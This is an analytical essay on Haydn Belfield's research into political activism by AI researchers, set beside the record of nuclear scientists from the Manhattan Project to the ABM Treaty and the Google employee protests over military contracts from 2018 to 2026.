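# Haydn Belfield on activism by AI researchers and nuclear scientists

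## What Belfield wrote, and how much of it concerns nuclear scientists

Haydn Belfield researches arms control and the governance of artificial intelligence. Part of his work deals with the political influence of small groups of scientists whom companies and governments need, and who sometimes try to decide what becomes of the technology they build. Physicists were in that position in the 1940s. Some of them urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb, many more helped to build it, and a number then spent decades trying to limit it. AI researchers came into a similar position in the 2010s, when technology companies competed to hire them and governments started asking them for advice. Belfield has written about both groups, but mostly in separate texts. His 2020 paper on AI researchers has three sentences that touch on the physicists.

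Belfield joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge group that studies threats to human survival, in January 2017, and took up a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. His thesis is about why arms control has worked better in some cases than others, across nuclear, biological and cyber weapons, and what lessons follow for international rules on AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield* page. He has also advised the British, American and Singaporean governments and several large technology companies, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Haydn Belfield* page. He therefore writes about AI researchers and their allies as a member of the group, which gives him access to the people involved and some reason to think well of their efforts.

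### The 2020 paper

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) asks what explains the political activity of AI researchers in recent years and what its prospects are. The six-page paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York. It covers 2013 to 2019 and concentrates on company and university laboratories in the United States and Europe, so it leaves out China's researchers. Belfield worked from open letters, press reports and the academic literature, and in the acknowledgments he thanks activists and diplomats for anonymous interviews.

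Belfield defines both of his key terms very broadly. "Activism" includes strikes and boycotts, but also standard setting, submissions to government inquiries, private conversations with decision-makers and the founding of new fields and organisations. The "AI community" includes researchers, engineers, faculty, graduate students, campaigners at non-profits and some other technology workers. It covers roughly anyone who would describe themselves as working on AI, or who analyses or campaigns on its effects.

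The breadth is useful because a researcher who quietly talks a minister out of a bad idea has done something political, and a study that counted only strikes would miss it. But it causes trouble later, because the two parts of Belfield's explanation for the community's success don't apply to the same people. One part is a coherent shared culture. Members go to the same conferences, publish on the same free sites, and have acted together on matters of their own, such as a boycott of a closed-access journal. The other part is scarcity. Employers wanted more AI specialists than they could find, which gave those specialists bargaining power. A campaigner at a non-profit may share the culture completely but can't threaten to resign from Google.

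Belfield drew this explanation from two bodies of theory. One concerns epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share beliefs and a policy aim, and the other concerns how workers organise and bargain. An appendix adds a third, on actors who can block a change by withholding their agreement. Universities were training more specialists, and Belfield was unsure whether demand for them would continue to exceed supply, or whether a much larger community would stay as united as one whose members had all met at the same small conferences.

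### Where the nuclear scientists come in

Belfield refers to nuclear scientists in only three sentences, all in the discussion of epistemic communities. In one, Belfield lists nuclear physicists with chemists, biologists and climate scientists as historical examples. In another, Belfield mentions the role of nuclear weapons scientists and strategists in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. In the last, Belfield reports that other scholars had doubted whether AI experts were yet coherent enough to do for military AI what the ABM experts had done.

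The 2020 paper gives no account of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, or of Pugwash, the conferences at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Nuclear scientists are also missing from the half of the paper about workers and employers, although the Manhattan Project employed many of them and would seem an obvious case. These omissions make nuclear scientists look good, because their only role in the paper is helping to bring about an arms control treaty.

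In a long 2022 essay for people who work on AI risk, Belfield argued that physicists in the 1940s and defence experts in the 1950s had pushed the United States into crash weapons programmes against rivals who were not racing. He warned his readers that they could make the same mistake. He and Christian Ruhl then presented the two cases to governments in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They extended the warning to space, cyber and hypersonic weapons, but acknowledged that some crash programmes are justified.

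Belfield saw the 2020 and 2022 texts as connected. When readers of the essay discussed how few scientists had left the Manhattan Project, he referred them to the 2020 paper, which argues that leaving, or threatening to leave, can influence what happens. But he never combined the two into a single study of AI researchers and nuclear scientists, so the comparison has to draw on an academic paper about how researchers get their way and two warnings about what can result when they do.

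Belfield's later work takes nuclear institutions as its precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025), which he finished in September 2024, proposed AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. States and companies would cooperate to get access to advanced chips. He notes that many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In this proposal, leverage over AI companies comes from scarce hardware rather than scarce talent, which was its source in his 2020 work.

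### The ethics and safety record

The 2020 paper surveys three areas of activism: autonomous weapons, protests by employees at technology companies, and "ethics and safety". The last is the broadest, and Belfield treats a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as its landmark. The conference produced a research agenda and an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a list of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, and other groups later wrote over a dozen further sets. Belfield also credits the community with several new organisations.

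| Founded | Organisation | What it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2014 | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning | Academic workshop series |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | AI developer, at first a non-profit |
| August 2016 | Centre for Human-Compatible AI | University research centre |
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | Membership body, with over 90 companies and non-profits by 2020 |
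| October 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | University research centre |
| November 2016 | Algorithmic Justice League | Campaign and research group |
| October 2017 | DeepMind Ethics and Society | Research unit inside a company |
| November 2017 | AI Now Institute | Research institute |
| November 2017 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | British government advisory body |

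(Belfield was an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre, as he discloses in a footnote.)

The AI community had also influenced governments, contributing by Belfield's count to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. The European Commission had appointed a 52-person expert group from universities, civil society and industry, which wrote ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that coming EU regulation would build on the group's work.

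This is a lot of activity for five years, but it is harder to say how much it achieved. The signatures are weak evidence of achievement, since researchers give up almost nothing by signing a letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI, and no company was campaigning for the opposite. Belfield's definition of activism includes founding organisations, so a new institute counts as both activism and a result of activism on the day it opens. To know whether it achieved anything, one would need to know what a company or government did differently because it existed.

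Some of these bodies have at least lasted. In December 2025, more than nine years after the Partnership on AI began, Google DeepMind (2025) still described itself as a proud founding member. But membership alone doesn't show whether Google changed any products as a result.

### OpenAI as an achievement

In 2020 Belfield listed OpenAI among the things the AI community had built to make AI safer. Its founders had set it up as a non-profit to develop AI for the general benefit, but by the time the paper appeared he already needed a footnote to explain that it was now "a company with a non-profit mission". His later paper, written four years on, cites estimates that it cost about $50,000 to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, and about $41 million to train GPT-4, which took 10,000 times as much computing power. It also names OpenAI's GPT-5 first among the models he expected government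 safety institutes to test, placing OpenAI among the developers that governments needed to check.

OpenAI has published a frontier safety policy, which could be cited in defence of the original entry, but so have many companies with no roots in the safety debate. Such a policy sets out how a developer will watch for dangerous capabilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean firm Naver. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. The wider safety movement may well have contributed to this pattern, but there is little reason here to think that founding OpenAI in particular mattered.

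OpenAI's policies may have done some good, but its founders also added another strong competitor to the field. Nobody can show whether AI would have developed more slowly or more safely without it. Belfield defined the activists' aim as promoting effects of AI that they themselves consider positive, and as of 2026 it is unclear whether founding OpenAI achieved that. The founding does show that a few researchers with enough money behind them could change the course of the industry. Belfield's 2022 essay is largely about how well-meaning scientists can have that kind of power and regret what they did with it.

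### Did the activism cause any of this?

Activists may not have caused an outcome even when it is clearly good from their point of view. Belfield chose his examples to illustrate a phenomenon, and a list of campaigns followed by welcome events can't show which campaigns caused those events. He acknowledges that the survey is meant "to motivate the discussion" and refers readers who want a fuller record to the AI Now Institute's annual reviews.

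This is a fair defence of the survey, but a weaker defence of the analysis that follows, because Belfield goes on to explain the successes. He takes five conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments and five under which workers tend to win against management, finds most of them present, and concludes that they may account for what the AI community achieved. If the British government would have set up its data ethics centre anyway, there was no achievement for those conditions to explain. Belfield does assert a link in a footnote, where he says the AI community proposed the centre and argued for it, but he gives no evidence of what ministers would have done otherwise.

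Not every case in the paper is a clear success, so the cases could be used to better test what makes activism succeed. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested. In the same year workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce wrote open letters against their companies' dealings with American immigration and border agencies, and Belfield concedes that those efforts were less clearly successful. All four were large technology companies facing public protest from their own skilled staff. Belfield reports the difference in outcomes but does not examine why Google gave way and the others did not. A close comparison would reveal more about the causes of success than further examples like Google's.

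Another difficulty is that his survey stops in 2019, and a success can later be reversed. He thought then that protest had interrupted the relationship between the American military and the technology companies, and had perhaps complicated it permanently. But the 2018 protests did not bring about a lasting separation. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), Fujimoto and Benz described arms manufacturers forming partnerships with AI companies, and called on researchers to work with military leaders and diplomats on controls.

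The question of cause matters most for regulation, which Belfield has explained in two different ways. In 2020 he presented the coming EU rules as a product of the community's work. In the 2024 paper he wrote that new rules for the most advanced AI in the United States, China, the EU and Britain had come out of governments' concerns about national security, above all the fear that AI would help people make cyber-weapons and biological weapons. Both accounts could be true. Officials may have learned to worry about such misuse from AI researchers; Belfield himself co-authored a widely cited 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Or they may have reached the same worry through their own security agencies and then found the researchers useful. Counting signatures, institutes and strategies can't show which happened. That would require a record of what officials believed beforehand and who told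 them what.

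## How scientists influence governments through expertise

Political scientists have studied whether and how experts changed officials' minds on a number of policies, often using the concept of an epistemic community. Belfield used this concept for half of his explanation of what AI researchers had achieved. The nuclear case he cites, the ABM Treaty of 1972, is one of the best-known successes in this literature. Nuclear scientists had a much more mixed record in their earlier campaigns, when governments often listened to them but didn't do what they wanted.

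### What an epistemic community is

Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems they work on, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

Scientists gain influence when officials don't understand a problem well enough to know which policy would serve their interests. The officials ask specialists, who explain what causes what. The explanation narrows the options officials consider and can change what they think their country's interests are. If the specialists then take posts in ministries or international bodies, their views can outlast the crisis that made officials consult them. But Haas also allows for a more cynical version, in which leaders consult experts to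 justify a policy they already want and can blame the experts if it goes wrong, though an outsider could easily mistake this for influence.

An interest group also has shared values and a policy aim. But according to Haas, if new evidence undermined the group's beliefs about cause and effect, it would carry on in the policy debate, whereas members of an epistemic community would withdraw. In disputes over whaling, he counts the cetologists, who study whales, as an epistemic community, but not the industry's managers or the environmentalists who lobbied against them. A whole profession, such as economics, is not an epistemic community either, because its members may have the same training but want different things, though a group within it, such as Keynesian economists, could be one.

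An epistemic community influences a government only if officials trust its judgement. The members of a workforce have power because they can stop work, whether or not anyone believes what they say, and they only have to agree on their demands. A machine-learning engineer can belong to both groups, for example by advising a ministry while also threatening to resign.

Much of what Belfield calls the AI community would have trouble passing Haas's test. If good evidence showed that autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, some researchers who oppose these weapons would change their minds. But many campaigners object to a machine deciding to kill anyone, and no casualty figures would answer that objection. The objection may be sound, but it rests on a moral principle, and computer scientists have no special authority on moral principles.

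### When experts persuade

Belfield judged the community's prospects against five conditions, which he credits to Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013). Cross condensed them from another scholar's summary of earlier studies, and each condition groups several findings.

| Experts are more persuasive when | Belfield's verdict on AI in 2020 | Belfield's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
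| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Met: AI raised new and complex issues that had become prominent | The sense of crisis may fade, but complexity and salience will last |
| They have access to decision-makers and understand other actors | Met: they had access to top officials and executives, and anticipated the positions of national delegations in weapons talks | Access will continue; whether they will still anticipate others is open |
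| The policy field is coherent: it has respected data, a technical subject, and aims that fit existing norms | Met: researchers had measured bias and error rates, for example | Data will improve, except on the humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons, which nobody can measure before their use |
| They act early, or in a technical phase | Met: activism in 2015 helped shape the terms of debate | The terms will become fixed, though new capabilities will keep raising new problems |
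| They are credible, and more cohesive than their rivals | Largely met: the community agreed that companies and governments should take AI's impacts seriously | Credibility will hold; supporters of military work may become the more cohesive side |

The third verdict is too generous. In Cross's summary, experts do better when an issue involves natural systems, such as the environment, than when it involves social ones. Belfield replaces "natural systems" with "technical systems", then observes that AI issues involve technical systems interacting with social ones. The change matters because atmospheric chemistry works the same way whatever governments want, whereas the effects of an AI system depend heavily on who uses it and for what. He also gives no evidence that the community's aims fit existing norms. A call for safe and beneficial AI probably fits most governments' norms, but a ban on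 a promising class of weapons doesn't fit those of most armed forces.

He also leaves out one of Cross's findings about uncertainty, that experts have more influence when decision-makers are unhappy with their past policies. An official who thinks current policy works has less reason to listen to someone proposing another.

Nobody knows how much each condition matters, or whether four out of five are enough. The five conditions come from separate studies, and Cross complains that most research on epistemic communities looks at single cases. She also cites two critics, David Toke and Ronald Krebs, who argue that scholars have overstated the influence of these communities and too readily assumed that they have access to policymakers. She hypothesizes that internal cohesion matters most, and that members build it through shared training, personal relationships and professional standards. If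 she is right, Belfield's worry about a community that had outgrown its small conferences concerned the most important of the five conditions.

### How experts helped produce the ABM Treaty

Adler (1992) argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American epistemic community developed the ideas behind the ABM Treaty. Some of its members were physicists who had worked in wartime laboratories, including those of the Manhattan Project. Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi, Herbert York and Jerome Wiesner sat on the first President's Science Advisory Committee, which gave them direct access to Dwight Eisenhower. Other members were economists and mathematicians, including Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory to the arms race. Several of them were at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force.

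Their main idea was that defending a country's population against missiles could make nuclear war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield would do little against an attack by all 1,000. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the other side's missiles, the shield might stop the 100 that remain. The owner now has a reason to strike first in a crisis, and the other country has a reason to build more missiles or to fire before it loses them. By this argument, both countries are safer if they agree not to build shields.

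Few politicians or generals would have thought of this themselves. Adler notes that most senior officers found the experts' theories odd. Wiesner, by his own account, came to the subject through a 1957 study of American defences. The study convinced him that the United States could not really protect its people in a nuclear war, and that no defensive effort would prevent enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union kept matching it.

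The experts worked out the theory around 1960, in summer studies and in seminars at Harvard and MIT, and published it in books that officials read. In 1961 Wiesner became John F. Kennedy's science adviser and Congress created an arms control agency, so people who held these views had government posts. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to accept the argument against a nationwide shield. In June 1967 he presented it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it, saying that defence was moral and attack was not.

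American scientists had been making the same argument to their Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller bilateral study group. Formal negotiations began in 1969, and in May 1972 the two governments agreed to limit themselves to two missile-defence sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. Adler argues that the American government chose the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiating, and that the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union.

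Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. The interceptors of the time were expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack. People in Chicago, Boston and Seattle protested against plans to station nuclear-armed interceptors near them, and in August 1969 the Senate came within a vote of stopping Richard Nixon's version of the system. Soviet leaders may have been less impressed by the theory than worried that the Americans would build a better shield. The treaty's supporters also had different aims, and *The purposes of arms control* (2018) argues that they managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. Someone who cared only about national advantage could support the treaty because it traded a system that Congress might not fund for limits on Soviet missiles.

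Adler's account is strongest in explaining the content of the treaty. The experts' theory explains why the United States saw defences as a danger and why it asked its rival to limit them too. Cost and public protest can explain why it built few interceptors, but not these other decisions. It's less clear that the theory explains why both governments signed. Haas similarly concludes from earlier research that experts influence the form of a policy, but that whether states follow their advice still depends strongly on the distribution of power between those states. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted a missile defence and no longer had a rival of equal strength to bargain with.

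### What nuclear scientists tried before 1963

The comparison with scientists' campaigns in the first two decades after Hiroshima is not Belfield's. Those campaigns are useful because the scientists' access to governments and the results of that access both varied widely, but campaigns with more access did not generally achieve more.

In late 1945 veterans of the Manhattan Project formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. In August 1946 Congress instead passed a law that gave control to a civilian commission. The scientists had clearly won on who would be in charge, but the commission went on to produce thousands of warheads.

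The scientists also wanted international control of atomic energy, and they had extraordinary access to government in pursuing it. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the main source of the ideas in a State Department report of March 1946. The report proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The American government presented an altered version to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, refused to accept it, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. The scientists had persuaded their own government of much of what they wanted, but they had no comparable influence over Joseph Stalin.

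In July 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, who had great prestige but no official role, issued the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. It warned that nuclear war might end the human race and asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. No government changed its policy as a direct result. But the manifesto also called on scientists to meet, and in July 1957, 22 people from ten countries, including three Soviet scientists, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meeting produced no agreement between governments, but it opened a line of communication that was later used to convey the argument about missile defence. Its most plausible effect on a treaty therefore came 15 years later, in combination with many other causes.

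Linus Pauling, an American chemist, tried mass persuasion. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations an appeal from more than 9,000 scientists to end nuclear tests. In April 1962, days after Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests, Pauling picketed the White House, then attended a dinner there for Nobel laureates. His access had no apparent effect at the time, but in August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

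His appeal probably helped, by adding scientific authority to the public's fear of radioactive fallout. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders into wanting some kind of agreement. The treaty's scope also reflected a technical problem that government scientists had been working on since a conference of Western and Soviet experts in Geneva in 1958. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the Americans wanted, so the treaty still allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

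The experts in Geneva couldn't resolve that disagreement by reasoning. According to a study Adler cites, the Western participants often expected to persuade the other side by logical argument. By 1963, the nuclear scientists had succeeded mostly where their own government was undecided, or where a measure was easy to verify and required the armed forces to give up little.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

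In the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets without a human choosing each one, AI researchers have come closest to repeating the nuclear scientists' role. A group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013. Late that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, agreed to discuss the subject. In July 2015 researchers published an open letter expressing concern about the weapons, which 4,500 specialists in AI and robotics had signed by the time Belfield wrote. Another letter followed when the UN talks moved from informal meetings to a group of governmental experts. Members of the AI community also talked privately with diplomats and made videos for a mass audience.

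This is good evidence of access and some evidence of influence over the agenda. But non-governmental organisations did much to set the terms of the debate. A British campaign group, Article 36, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which diplomats still use to describe what they want to preserve.

Researchers got their quickest result by threatening a boycott. In April 2018, 50 of them said they would stop all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The threat depended on the researchers' expertise, because KAIST had to value their collaboration, but they did not have to convince KAIST that they were right. The threat may also have achieved less than it appears to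 have, because KAIST may never have planned to develop such weapons.

Matthijs Maas and Kenneth Payne had doubted that AI experts were coherent enough to match the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) community. Belfield conceded that the AI experts had neither won a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems nor blocked military research. But he replied that they had put these weapons firmly on the international agenda, and that their campaign looked much like those against landmines and cluster munitions at a similar stage. He added that he was looking at activism on other topics as well as weapons.

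The comparison with landmines was already doubtful in 2020. The international campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each took about five years from launch to treaty, while the campaign against LAWS had by then run for almost seven years without one. Governments also concluded both earlier bans outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single large military power can hold up the rest. On the wider set of topics, a community can agree that AI should be safe and still be divided on whether to work for an army, which is what Maas and Payne were asking about.

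Belfield could have drawn a better reply from Adler's study, which he and Maas both relied on. It describes the arms control community as several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. Some of its scientists wanted disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND on the vulnerability of bombers had shaped the debate, publicly defended missile defence in 1969. If a group this divided could influence a treaty, AI experts may not need to agree on much either. They do need a specific proposal that all the factions can support, and the nuclear experts had one in limits on missile defence. A ban on LAWS has not united AI researchers in this way, some of whom would rather help armed forces use AI carefully.

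### The UN talks in November 2026

The talks reached a decision at a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. Partway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). After five days and a night of negotiation, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). The agreement does not commit them to a ban. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding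 rules, and Russia's opposition in particular weakened the outcome.

Journalists disagreed about how to describe this. An Associated Press report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), described the effort as running aground, while Agence France-Presse described a path towards an agreement in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Both descriptions are reasonable, because thirteen years after the campaign began, governments have agreed to write a text, but the states with the most to give up have not agreed to be bound by it.

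Belfield forecast that the issues would lose their novelty, that the terms of debate would become more fixed, and that the area might become more political. The community's "window of influence" might therefore shrink, but was unlikely to close. The first part of this forecast looks right for autonomous weapons. Governments now have settled positions, and states that make advanced weapons are politically divided from states that mostly don't. The prediction that the window was unlikely to close is hard to test, because almost any result short of a complete collapse of the talks would be consistent with it.

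Belfield's reason for expecting the window to stay open is more doubtful. He expected the subject to remain uncertain and complex, and it has, but uncertainty helps experts when officials don't know what they want. The American, Russian and Israeli governments seem sure that they don't want binding limits, and a clearer explanation of how the weapons work may only confirm that view, a problem Oppenheimer also faced in 1946.

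Drafting may still give researchers a new opportunity, because it makes part of the debate technical again. Someone has to define the weapons, specify what a human operator must know and be able to stop, and find a way to check that states comply. Checking compliance is harder than it was for missile defence. American and Soviet satellites could count large radars and launch sites, but an army could use a software update to let a drone fire without human permission. Unless experts find a way to verify such limits, governments that distrust one another will have little reason to accept them.

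## How researchers gain leverage by refusing to work

Scientists who fail to persuade a government can still refuse to build what it wants. Belfield opens his 2020 paper with a 2019 quotation from Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Hassabis said that AI researchers should "vote with their feet", and that they had a lot of individual power because they were in short supply. In April 2026, when Hassabis still ran DeepMind, more than 600 Google staff asked the company not to sign a contract for classified military work, and it signed one hours later. Belfield's analysis helps explain why a similar protest worked in 2018, but is less helpful in explaining why this one failed.

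### Exit, voice and bargaining power

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an objectionable situation, which he called exit, and staying to try to change it, which he called voice. An engineer who resigns over a weapons contract uses exit, and one who signs a letter against it uses voice. Managers have more reason to take the letter seriously if they think the people who signed it might leave. Voice can concern what a company does in the world as well as pay and conditions. Belfield gives the example of American employees who pressed their firms to publicly support LGBT rights.

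Whether managers give way depends on bargaining power, which is the ability to impose losses on the other side if there is no agreement, and to avoid or bear one's own. Suppose a contract is worth $10 million to a company, and three engineers say they will resign if it goes ahead. The company should sign if it can replace them for $1 million, but it should turn the contract down if their departure would delay a product worth $50 million and it believes they would leave. The threat is easier to believe if the engineers have savings and other job offers.

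### The five factors in 2020

Belfield took five factors from a 2010 article by Kenneth Dau-Schmidt and Benjamin Ellis on when workers tend to win against management. He thought four of them favoured AI researchers.

Researchers' leverage depends partly on the kind of product their company makes. A carmaker can build up stock before a strike, but online services need constant maintenance. Companies such as Google also depend on the public using their services, so bad publicity hurts them more than it hurts Palantir, a data-analysis firm that relies on large clients.

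The structure of bargaining was the exception, because few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements stopped many from speaking publicly even after they left. But researchers had savings and could move to similarly paid jobs elsewhere.

The remaining economic factors concern how hard the staff are to replace. AI companies needed highly skilled people and couldn't run on minimal staff, though Belfield warned that this might change if they moved from research towards implementation. Estimates of the talent pool ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, too widely to show how scarce the talent was. Pay was better evidence, and Belfield cites a 2018 New York Times report that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Universities couldn't increase the supply quickly because a doctorate takes four to six years.

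As evidence of commitment to collective action, Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers. It found that 16% of those working in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The difference is striking, but the survey measures individual departures and can't show how many people would have acted together. Someone who quietly takes a job elsewhere makes the company find a replacement, but also leaves the remaining objectors with one fewer ally.

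### Who can veto military AI

In an appendix, Belfield describes the same conflict in terms of veto players, a concept from the political scientist George Tsebelis. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In 2020, American AI researchers mostly did not work on lethal autonomous weapons. Belfield argues that for such work to become widespread, the government, the management of AI organisations and their employees would all have to agree. Officials and managers seemed to have thought that only they had to agree, until the protests showed that employees did too.

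Change is harder when there are more veto players, when they want different things, and when each group is united. Belfield found that this case had few veto players, but that many employees wanted very different things from the other two players, and that the workforce was fairly united.

The model describes a single company better than a whole country. Google's staff may be able to keep Google out of a project, but the government can then buy from someone else. A national veto would require refusals at enough capable suppliers that the rest couldn't do the job. Even inside one company, the employees' veto is informal, since managers don't have to hold a staff vote before signing a contract. It is a form of bargaining power, and it lasts only as long as managers think overriding their staff would be worse than giving way.

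### Google in 2018

In March 2018 Google's staff and the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By Belfield's count, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and several resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, which included a promise not to develop weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, according to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

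Employees also protested other issues that year. In August they learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and wrote another open letter. Two of them complained that opposing one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment and misconduct. The walkout helped end the forced arbitration that had kept employees' disputes out of court, but only for full-time workers.

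The Maven case fits all five factors reasonably well, except that there was no union. Google had a public reputation to protect, its engineers could easily find other work, and thousands of them acted together. Google also had little to lose by giving way, because Maven was a small part of its business. But the protest had much less effect on the Pentagon, which carried on with Maven through other contractors, including Palantir.

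### The Pentagon contract of 2026

Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, along with a similar one on surveillance, as AFP reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Managers had made the weapons pledge under pressure from staff less than seven years earlier.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

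*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how Alex Turner, a research scientist there, spent months trying to prevent a similar deal at Google. He guessed that the company wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might care if about ten hard-to-replace people did. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, but Turner never heard their verdict.

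Dean did sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that Google employees' signatures had added to some officials' doubts about Google. Some of these officials already distrusted the company because it had dropped Maven, and feared it might back out again. So the 2018 protest was still affecting Google's relations with the Pentagon almost eight years later.

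IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google still signed a deal with the Pentagon on the same Monday that more than 600 employees publicly asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse. Under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, also said that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful use. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms, and by 5 May the Pentagon had announced a set of agreements, as Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) noted.

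Turner left, and by July he knew of one other person leaving over the deal, a director in Android security. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, stopped working the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. She had first tried to change the company from inside. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss the Israeli contract at a team meeting.

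### What had changed since 2018

Some of the change fits Belfield's factors. Fewer people took part. The letter against the 2026 contract reached about 1,000 signatures, a third of the Maven total, although Google had grown a great deal since Maven. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the contract, because Google had never clearly announced it to them. Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, said that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Belfield had counted mailing lists and chat rooms, which the employer owned, among the community's main resources for organising.

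Jobs had also become less secure. In July 2026 union leaders gave Pichai a petition from 4,500 workers asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). More than four times as many workers signed it as had signed against the military contract. The petitions may have reached different people, so this doesn't prove that staff cared less about weapons, but workers who are worried about losing their jobs have a good reason not to threaten to quit.

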